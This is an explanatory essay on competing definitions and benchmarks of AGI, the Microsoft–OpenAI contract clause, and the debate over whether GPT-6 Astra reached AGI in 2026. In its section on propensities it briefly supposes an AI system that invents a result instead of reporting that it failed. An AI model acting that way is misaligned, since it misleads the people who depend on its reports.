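If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 10 gets 100 percent, one that takes 20 gets 25 percent, and one that takes 100 gets 1 percent. Beating the baseline earns a small, capped bonus. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15. Suppose a system matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or about 47 percent. The overall score is the average across all the games.

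The human baseline is demanding because it leaves out everyone who gave up. A person who solved half the games at the baseline speed and got nowhere in the rest would score only 50 percent. The scoring is also lenient, because the formula counts only moves in the game. A system can do an enormous amount of computing before each move without lowering its score, although the foundation reports the cost of a run separately. From a perfect score, we would learn that a system needs no more moves than people do, but we would learn little about how much time, energy or money it needs.

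In March 2026, the highest-scoring model on ARC-AGI-3 was Anthropic's Opus 4.6, at 0.5 percent. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 percent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With OpenAI's own harness, it had reached 99.9 percent, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

A harness is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and instructions, and researchers disagree about whether scores achieved with one should count. The foundation argued in March that future AGI would not need special help with each new task. It had hired researchers to build harnesses for three of the public games and then tried them on the other public games. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game, but on another game the model scored 0 with or without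 it. The foundation concluded that scores achieved with a harness partly measure its designers' cleverness.

In Google DeepMind's 2026 paper on measuring AGI, Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and people use the complete product rather than the bare model. They admit that this is a little like deciding that a calculator makes its owner more intelligent. Testing the whole system makes more sense for predicting what it will do at work. But for measuring how well the model copes with something unfamiliar, the foundation is right to worry about help from people who know the test.

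The foundation also keeps systems built specially for ARC-AGI-3 off its official leaderboard. Such systems can score well, but a program that learns these games quickly may be no use for anything else. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a team called Tufa Labs won that year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 percent, after winning a 2025 preview contest with 12.58 percent.

Even for a general-purpose model, failure on ARC-AGI-3 is more informative than success. The foundation's definition of AGI covers every skill a human can acquire, so a system that cannot learn simple games as efficiently as people does not meet it, while a system that can has met it only for a certain kind of game. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar point in September in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, writing that success on ARC-AGI is impressive but does not prove AGI, despite the benchmark's name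 (Marcus, 2026). He expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

### Levels of AGI

Other researchers define AGI by comparison with what people can do. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sorts AI systems by performance and generality. Narrow systems do a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while general systems handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples below come from the paper and date from 2023.

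| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | People doing small online tasks for a computer system |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early program that moved virtual blocks on command | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
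| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet; this would be superintelligence |

Deep Blue, which has almost no universal intelligence, is near the top of the grid's narrow column. This placement reflects its skill at chess and doesn't imply that it is good at anything else.

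"Skilled adults" means people who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, the comparison is with adults who are literate and fluent in English. To count as Competent AGI, a system must reach at least the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, and it may do much better on some of them. The paper does not specify which tasks, so "most" is as open to interpretation as it is in OpenAI's Charter, and a system could reach Competent with serious gaps.

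A model can also appear in two places in the grid. The language models of 2023 were Emerging as general systems but Competent as narrow ones for some tasks, such as writing short essays. This probably explains why later accounts of the paper differ. Aguilera Briones reports that the paper classes frontier models as Emerging and that no public system had reached Competent AGI, the level closest to most earlier ideas of AGI. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that the paper classes them as Competent narrow AI. Both ratings apply to models that are now three years old.

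### Ten abilities and one score

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues replace the open-ended list of tasks with tests from human psychology. They define AGI as an AI system whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. They decide which abilities this involves using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many different tests and studying which scores tend to rise and fall together. Most major intelligence tests now follow this theory.

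Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the theory and scored each out of 10 points. They define AGI as a total score of 100 percent.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra, geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
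| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a film seen last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Write down what somebody says | 0 | 6 |
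| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each score is the sum of smaller scores. GPT-4's 6 for reading and writing, for instance, consists of 0 out of 1 for recognizing letters, 2 out of 3 for reading comprehension, 3 out of 3 for writing and 1 out of 3 for English usage.

In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still gave scores only for two older models, GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57 percent doesn't indicate how the models of late 2026 would score.

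The definition describes tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone may test a system on them with the best material available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers. But two people can honestly give the same model different scores, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge.

On this measure, a score of 100 percent represents someone who has mastered every area on the list, which is a higher standard than having a college degree. Many graduates would fall short of AGI because they have forgotten calculus or cannot keep a beat, although most would easily outperform GPT-5 at remembering a film they saw last weekend.

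Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories because they did not keep what they learned from one conversation to the next. Developers can work around this by giving a model a long record of earlier work or letting it search for information. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area hides a weakness in another. They argue that rereading a long record takes a lot of computation and eventually fails on tasks that require weeks of experience. Burnell and colleagues ask only how well a system keeps track of information over time. If these workarounds served a model as well as memory serves a person, it might pass DeepMind's memory test even though Hendrycks and colleagues still saw a gap.

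A more basic question is whether tests designed for humans work on machines. Psychologists can learn a lot about a person from a few hours of testing because human abilities tend to be correlated. Krakauer points out that "general intelligence" in psychology means this correlation, not the number of things somebody can do. Someone who can solve calculus problems can almost certainly remember what happened yesterday, so psychologists don't need to test for it. GPT-5, however, got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories.

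Krakauer looked for the same correlation in AI by collecting the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks. Among the 19 models with complete results on five of the benchmarks, one common factor accounted for 90 percent of the variation, compared with 40 to 60 percent in typical studies of people. The models looked more "general" than humans by this measure, but their scores would rise together anyway because newer models are better at nearly everything and models learn from much the same text. The five benchmarks covered knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, and did not test memory from one day to the next. Krakauer also found signs, based on only four models, that the common factor weakened once companies released models specialized in reasoning.

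### Can strengths make up for gaps?

GPT-4's total of 27 doesn't show that it scored zero on four of the ten abilities (8 + 6 + 4 + 0 + 2 + 0 + 4 + 0 + 0 + 3 = 27). Each ability is worth 10 points, so the total is the ordinary average of the ten percentage scores, and the model's knowledge makes up for its inability to see or hear.

A geometric mean penalizes gaps much more heavily. It is the tenth root of the product of the ten percentages, so one zero makes the whole mean zero. GPT-4's geometric mean is zero, and so is GPT-5's, because of its single zero for storing memories.

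*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential area, and that strength in one should not make up for failure in another. Abilities depend on one another. Reasoning, for example, needs working memory. A complex machine is similarly limited by its weakest essential part.

Fourati's measure uses a family of averages that become stricter as a number, p, gets smaller:

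AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s_n are the scores for the n abilities. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. A system with scores of 90 and 10 gets 50, 30 and 18 on these three averages, while one with two scores of 50 gets 50 on all of them. Fourati calculates the result for every value of p from 1 to −1 and averages them, which amounts to measuring the area under a curve. This gives GPT-4 7 percent and GPT-5 24 percent. The ordinary averages in the same analysis are 27 and 58 percent. Fourati used an earlier figure for GPT-5, and the current version of the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues gives 57 percent.

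Because a single zero makes the geometric mean 0, Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, which raises GPT-5's geometric mean to 16. But this result depends on the number chosen, and one a hundred times smaller would lower the mean to about 10 with no change in the model. Fourati also observes that 24 percent is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which ranged from about 10 to 18 percent. This is weak support, because there is no reason why percentages on two different scales should match.

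It is also doubtful that all ten abilities are essential. A blind adult might score zero for visual processing, and a geometric mean would then put that person's general intelligence at zero, which is plainly wrong. Fourati's objection is much more convincing for memory, since someone who could never form a new memory would struggle with most jobs and most of daily life. Neither kind of average can settle which gaps matter, and researchers have to decide that before deciding how far strengths may make up for gaps.

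Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They warn that a system scoring 90 percent overall but zero on storing memories would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. They also describe their equal weights as one reasonable choice among several, though some critics see value judgements in any choice of weights. Fourati agrees that no single number can fully capture general intelligence. They still disagree, mostly about which number people should see if they see only one.

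### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem by not calculating a total. They divide cognition into ten faculties, eight of which are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-control. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. The researchers then propose a procedure in three stages:

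1. Test the AI system on many tasks for each faculty. The questions should be private, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of people, under the same conditions and with the same tools.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms, and present the ten results as a profile.

The people tested should be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. *Levels of AGI* instead compares systems with skilled adults. The two standards can give different results, since a system might know more law than 80 percent of adults but less than almost every lawyer. A representative sample is also easier to check against than the "well-educated adult" of Hendrycks and colleagues, because researchers would recruit these people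 and measure what they can do.

Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles. A system below the human median in even one of the ten faculties would probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median in all ten should do well in many settings. One at the 99th percentile in all ten would match nearly anyone in the sample in every faculty, but the researchers would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

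Being above the median in all ten faculties is harder than being a median person. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would manage it. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share must be much larger, but it is certainly less than half. An AI system could therefore miss this standard and still have a better overall profile than most people.

The framework has not yet produced a measurement of AGI. The paper's three profiles describe imaginary systems, because good tests do not yet exist for many of the faculties on its list. When Burnell and colleagues announced the framework in March 2026, Google offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Chollet considers learning the core of intelligence.

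### What the measures leave out

Most of these measures give little or no weight to physical skill. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude it because they want to measure the mind, which is sensible for a definition of intelligence, since paralysis does not make a person less intelligent. But an AI could then score 100 percent and be unable to change a bandage, while OpenAI's Charter, read literally, includes nursing in economically valuable work. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones. DeepMind's framework lists control of a body or robot in its "generation" category, but leaves out the details of touch and smell for now.

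Researchers have given autonomy only partial attention. ARC-AGI-3 requires a system to work out its own goal, but only inside a game that most people finish or abandon within minutes. Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale, from a tool that a person fully controls to an independent agent. They reason that a more capable system makes more autonomy possible, but people still choose how much to allow. None of these tests shows whether a system could run a project for a month. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that tests of separate faculties cannot replace testing the whole system on its intended work.

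Propensities are what a system tends to do, rather than what it can do. Two systems with identical ability profiles could behave differently when they cannot finish a task. If one reports the failure and the other invents a result, nobody would want to use the second. Burnell and colleagues call propensities critical for decisions about releasing a system, but leave them for separate study. Legg and Hutter's formula does not account for them, because it rewards success at whatever goal the environment sets.

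An average score can also hide unreliability. If a system gets each step of a task right 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only about 36 percent of the time. Burnell and colleagues warn that the same system can produce very different results when it repeats a task, so they want researchers to report how uncertain each score is. Hendrycks and colleagues give 4 points out of 100 for avoiding made-up facts, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on this. A model could therefore reach 96 percent and still regularly make up facts. Fourati's stricter average of the ten abilities would not reveal this either, because the model would still score 6 out of 10 for the ability concerned, which also covers quickly coming up with ideas and words.

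## Has AGI been reached, and who gets to say so?

AI reached AGI some years ago by the loosest definitions but still has not by the strictest, and nobody has tested it against several of the definitions in between. No official body decides which definition counts. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" in September 2026, he was giving a personal opinion about his company's newest model, GPT-6 Astra. Five months earlier, the same opinion might have had legal consequences, because the companies' rights under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft then depended on whether AGI had been reached.

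### The clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI planned to cover its costs by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. The prefix "pre-" mattered because Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI ever achieved AGI, as Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

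Declaring AGI would therefore have helped OpenAI at Microsoft's expense, and OpenAI would have been the one to declare it. OpenAI could have kept its best systems to itself or sold them through Microsoft's competitors, and Microsoft would have lost much of what it had paid for. In 2023 the columnist Matt Levine, whom Willison quotes, imagined OpenAI handing its investors a cheque for the most they were entitled to, saying "bye" and going back to benefiting humanity.

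Microsoft needed a test for AGI that OpenAI could not claim to have passed whenever it liked, and the Charter's phrase about economically valuable work was too vague for that. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had agreed the year before that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion, the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft.

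The $100 billion profit test is a strange definition of intelligence. A company might make that much from advertisements in a mediocre chatbot, while a machine as capable as any human might never make it if five competitors sold the same thing cheaply. The test makes much more sense as a contract term, because it meant that Microsoft could not lose its rights before OpenAI was able to pay its early investors in full. But it required only the ability to generate the profits, not the profits themselves, so the companies could still disagree about whether it had been met.

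In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Until the panel verified AGI, Microsoft kept its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and outside developers could buy access to the models only through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or through 2030, whichever came first.

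The panel took the final decision away from OpenAI, but its AI experts would still have needed a standard to apply. A joint statement on 27 February 2026 described the contractual definition and the process as unchanged. If that definition was still the one The Information had reported, the panel would have been judging how much money a company could make.

Two months later the companies dropped the trigger. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI may sell its products through any cloud provider, although they will normally appear on Azure first. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share, but OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft one through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft,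 OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, both took that last phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.

OpenAI gained the freedom to sell elsewhere, which it was already using. In February it had made Amazon's cloud the exclusive outside distributor of its platform for managing AI agents, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft gave up its exclusivity, and in return OpenAI gave up any chance of ending its payments to Microsoft by declaring AGI. One analyst quoted by Foley thought the deal might also calm regulators who disliked Microsoft's hold over its customers. Another saw Microsoft reducing its dependence on OpenAI as it worked more with Anthropic.

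Fixed dates are much easier to enforce than a definition of AGI. Two companies with strong reasons to get the definition right spent nearly seven years trying to make the term legally workable, then decided not to rely on a definition.

### What Brockman and Huang claimed

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Brockman told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. When people look back for the moment AGI arrived, he suggested, "I think it might be about this model."

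When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes this exchange from The New Stack and concludes that AGI has become "a marketing term". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) notes that Sam Altman had recently used almost the same words on a podcast.

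Brockman was vaguer still in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He called AGI "this blurry thing" and said that the model before Astra, Astra itself or the one after it would cross "most people's AGI threshold". That is a prediction about what people will accept as AGI, so checking it would take a survey.

On 6 September, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X, "AGI has arrived." He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and Huang promised 400,000 more. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).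 OpenAI's official account had listed benchmark results and avoided the term AGI.

Huang's financial interest is a good reason to ask for evidence, though it does not make him wrong. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes Gary Marcus's complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and that the post was an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Huang had at least given a definition in March, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI was already here. Roytburg (2026) recalled in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that he meant an AI that could create a company worth $1 billion. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that Astra could do this in theory, but that it would be "a hypothetical" until somebody built such a company with it.

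The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) made much the same objection as Marcus. The society, which has its own conference and journal on AGI, found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. It added that no generally accepted test exists, and that nobody had tested Astra on some of the abilities researchers consider part of general intelligence. The Next Web did report that Brockman was relying on OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", but that phrase is vague. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked Information Age which humans it meant, at which tasks, and with what tools.

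Johnson does not think the public evidence can establish that Astra is AGI, because AGI has no stable definition to measure it against. "I'd eat my hat," Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age, if people did not find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

Governments could not settle the question either. The American review of new models before release is voluntary and does not clear them for sale, and Europe has no check before release, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. The American review also would not establish whether a model is AGI, because it concerns safety, and a model can be dangerous without being general.

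Some economists look to investors instead. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that share prices are a poor guide because they reflect too many things at once. He prefers real interest rates (rates after inflation). By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected growth should add about one point to real rates, so the growth of 5 or 10 percent that some lab leaders talk about would push them towards 10 percent. Astra barely moved them. Halperin also cited a study by two economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that long-term government bond yields have on average fallen slightly around major model releases. This is good evidence that investors do not expect explosive economic growth soon, though they could be wrong. That evidence would count heavily under Satya Nadella's definition of AGI, which is about growth,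 but very little under one that measures reasoning or memory.

### How well Astra did

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page that announced the model, reports that Astra scored high in mathematics and much lower in office work.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor | Best Anthropic model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
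| Agents' Last Exam (using a computer) | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (academic questions) | 57.2% | Not given | 65.0% |

OpenAI changed five figures on that page after publishing it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra's rate of made-up answers on an internal test was changed from 4.2 percent to 2 percent, then back. None of the reported changes would determine whether Astra is AGI, but they are a reminder that OpenAI was evaluating its own model.

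In ARC Prize's own tests, Astra scored 99.9 percent on the small video games of ARC-AGI-3, and this result did the most to make the AGI claim sound plausible. For that score, Astra used an adapter that uses OpenAI's own software features. With the standard harness, which ARC Prize applies to every company's models, it scored 62.7 percent.

The two set-ups differ mainly in memory. In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The adapter also preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter, well above its best result without it. Losing its earlier reasoning seems to have hurt Astra's performance much more than any lack of thinking time. The adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard run.

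Early news reports, including The Next Web's, compared the 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7 percent with 7.8 percent, still an eightfold improvement. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure, because a machine might solve a game but would probably need far more trial and error. Astra's result is evidence that a model can learn something unfamiliar from little experience.

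Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, up from 30.2 percent. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, pointing out that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals.

A large improvement in learning unfamiliar games evidently doesn't guarantee one in paid work. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, gave Astra a score of 61 on its overall index, the same as Astra's predecessor and about five points behind the best Anthropic model. Astra did better on long office projects but worse on a benchmark that weights tasks by their economic value.

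### Astra against the definitions

In spring 2026, Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* compared the models of the day with four prominent definitions and found that they met none. The models could finish coding tasks of several hours at an expert level, but they were worse than almost everyone at tasks that took more than a couple of days, such as organizing a contractor to decorate a bathroom. They also often failed at simple web navigation. Astra is much better at using websites, but its launch results do not show whether it could organize a contractor.

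Repeating the exercise for Astra gives a more mixed answer, partly because some definitions are loose and partly because many of the tests are missing.

| Definition | Does Astra meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended ability through language (Agüera y Arcas) | Yes | Models did so by 2023 |
| "Can solve human-level problems" (OpenAI's website) | Yes | It solves very hard mathematics |
| "Generally smarter than humans" (OpenAI's mission statement) | Depends on the reading | It does not say which humans, or at what |
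| Better than humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's Charter) | No, if physical work counts; otherwise not shown | It failed most of AutomationBench |
| Able to create a $1 billion company (Huang) | Never tested | Nobody has built one this way |
| Learns any human skill as efficiently as people do (ARC Prize) | Not shown | The test covers only small games |
| At least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks ("Competent AGI" in *Levels of AGI*) | Never tested | Nobody has made the full comparison |
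| 100 percent on ten human abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Almost certainly not | It still makes up facts |
| Above the human median in ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | Never tested | Good tests for several faculties do not exist |
| Every ability of the human mind, including great discoveries (Hassabis) | No | It has produced nothing like general relativity |

The Charter's definition causes the most trouble for OpenAI because it is the company's own. Even if only computer work counts, the claim that Astra meets the definition requires evidence that it outperforms people at most of that work. Astra's score of 41.4 percent on AutomationBench is some evidence against this, although the benchmark is not a sample of the economy, and the score does not mean that Astra can do 41.4 percent of office work. The larger problem is that OpenAI's results table compares Astra with other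 models and gives no human scores, so it cannot show whether Astra outperforms people.

Astra's score for long-term memory, GPT-5's weakest point on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, would probably be disputed. OpenAI's coding product now lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier work, which is useful but looks like the kind of workaround that Hendrycks and colleagues refuse to count as memory. Brockman, by contrast, told Stratechery that whether a model remembers through its internal settings or a scratchpad is one of the "details", and that what matters is whether the system learns and adapts as one would expect. He is right if the aim is to predict what Astra can do at work, provided that the scratchpad works well enough. Made-up facts are harder to explain away. Artificial Analysis found that Astra hallucinated 51 percent of the time on its knowledge test, down from 92 percent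 for the previous model.

Todd has a practical reason for keeping the bar at human level. An AI with gaps remains a tool that makes people more productive, while one that can do nearly everything a person can would act more like a large addition to the workforce, and might enormously speed up science and economic growth. If people hear that AGI is already here and see that life is much the same, they may conclude that AGI doesn't matter much and be unprepared when it does arrive. Forrester, a consultancy, has the opposite worry. It thinks AGI has already arrived in a barely competent form, and that critics keep raising the requirements towards superintelligence.

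### The Marcus–Brundage test

The list of tasks that Marcus cited against Huang shows what Forrester has in mind. It comes from a bet he made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agree that an AI able to do eight of these ten things would be strong evidence of generality:

1. Follow a new film, laugh at the right moments, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions.
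2. Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write obituaries and short biographies up to the standard of the New York Times, without made-up facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
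7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, again with little or no help.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same condition.
10. Turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage have bet on whether AI will be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage gives $20,000. A panel of judges decides, and may count a task as feasible even if nobody has done it, as long as it would take roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Using a separate system for each task would not qualify, though some tailoring is allowed. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they did not want the bet to depend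 on robots.

By their own count, four of the tasks might be expected of an ordinary adult, two need an expert, and four push the limits of the most proficient people. An AI that could do everything an ordinary adult and a good professional can do would therefore score six and fail, because it would also need at least two tasks from the top group. Roytburg presents the list as making the standard of a "well-educated adult" tangible, but hardly any well-educated adults can write an Oscar-worthy screenplay. Forrester's complaint is fair. The bet would be good evidence for AGI if Brundage won, but his losing would be only weak evidence against it.

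Nobody has asked the judges to assess Astra. Its ARC-AGI-3 result is encouraging for the video-game task, though a commercial game is much more complex than ARC-AGI-3's grids of coloured cells. The task of converting proofs into a form a computer can check looks close to solved. In October 2026, Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had produced a computer-checked version of a proof of about 15,000 pages. The bet's rules, as later clarified, require success on all 20 of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. If AI manages that and the six easier tasks, it needs to produce only one great book, screenplay or discovery for Brundage to win.

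The mathematician Daniel Litt, whose doubts about the proof task led to that clarification, had made his own bet against AI writing a paper worthy of a prestigious journal. He has since conceded, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

### Did AGI arrive in 2023?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig think the September announcement came years late. In a 2023 essay, they argued that the language models of the time were already AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

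Their opponents could reply that a language model is a specialist too, since it is trained to predict the next word. In his interview with Musser, Agüera y Arcas answered that this task is special because predicting words across enough sentences requires knowledge about almost everything. To continue the sentence "She left the ice cream in a hot car, and an hour later", for example, a model needs to know both grammar and what heat does to ice cream. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability along the way. Musser points out that a person with brain damage may lose the use of words but still play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas sees no such clean separation between language and reasoning inside the models.

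Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. It would be more compact than a human, and would learn and reason better after reading far less. Goertzel has been using Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

These replies concern how well and how efficiently a system performs, which Agüera y Arcas treats as separate from generality. On generality alone his case is strong. Programs had already gone from doing one thing to attempting anything before 2023, and Astra made no comparable change. But his view implies that a chatbot that invented facts and struggled with arithmetic was already AGI. Knowing that a system is AGI would then do very little to answer what most people want to know, such as whether a machine could do their job.

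In 2026, an essay in *Nature* also declared that AGI was here. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus responded in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people who make such claims mistake high benchmark scores for real-world flexibility.

### From September to December 2026

Astra did not remain the best model for long. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one scale, gave it 169 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, November 2026). About a week later, Epoch found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2. The scale has no point marked "AGI", and the scores alone give no particular reason to single out 3 September.

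In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google ran a test close to Walsh's challenge. They gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, based on questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86 percent when they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and slightly altered versions of a question. Mistakes in visual perception caused 73 percent of the wrong answers. The results probably support Walsh, although people now have to search quite hard for the failures. For AGI, the drop in reliability seems more important than the remaining errors on a single try, because an employee who misreads one simple chart in seven needs somebody to check every chart.

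In the same months, AI solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. In September, an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, a central theory of particle physics, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the decades-old invariant subspace problem with a counterexample (*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026).

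These results make it hard to deny that AI can reason at the highest human level in at least one field. They are weaker evidence of generality, because a system can excel at mathematics and still misread a picture. The AGI Society also warned against crediting one system with another's work. A more capable internal model found the Navier–Stokes solution, and Astra formalized and checked it. Even the model that found it would not satisfy Hassabis, who is looking for original conjectures and theories.

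Hassabis thinks AGI is still in the future. In October he expected it within two to three years and said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer," as The Free Press Journal (October 2026) reported in *'It's Soon'*. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That is a narrower goal than AGI by most definitions, and it would be odd for it to remain unmet if machines already outperformed people at most valuable work.

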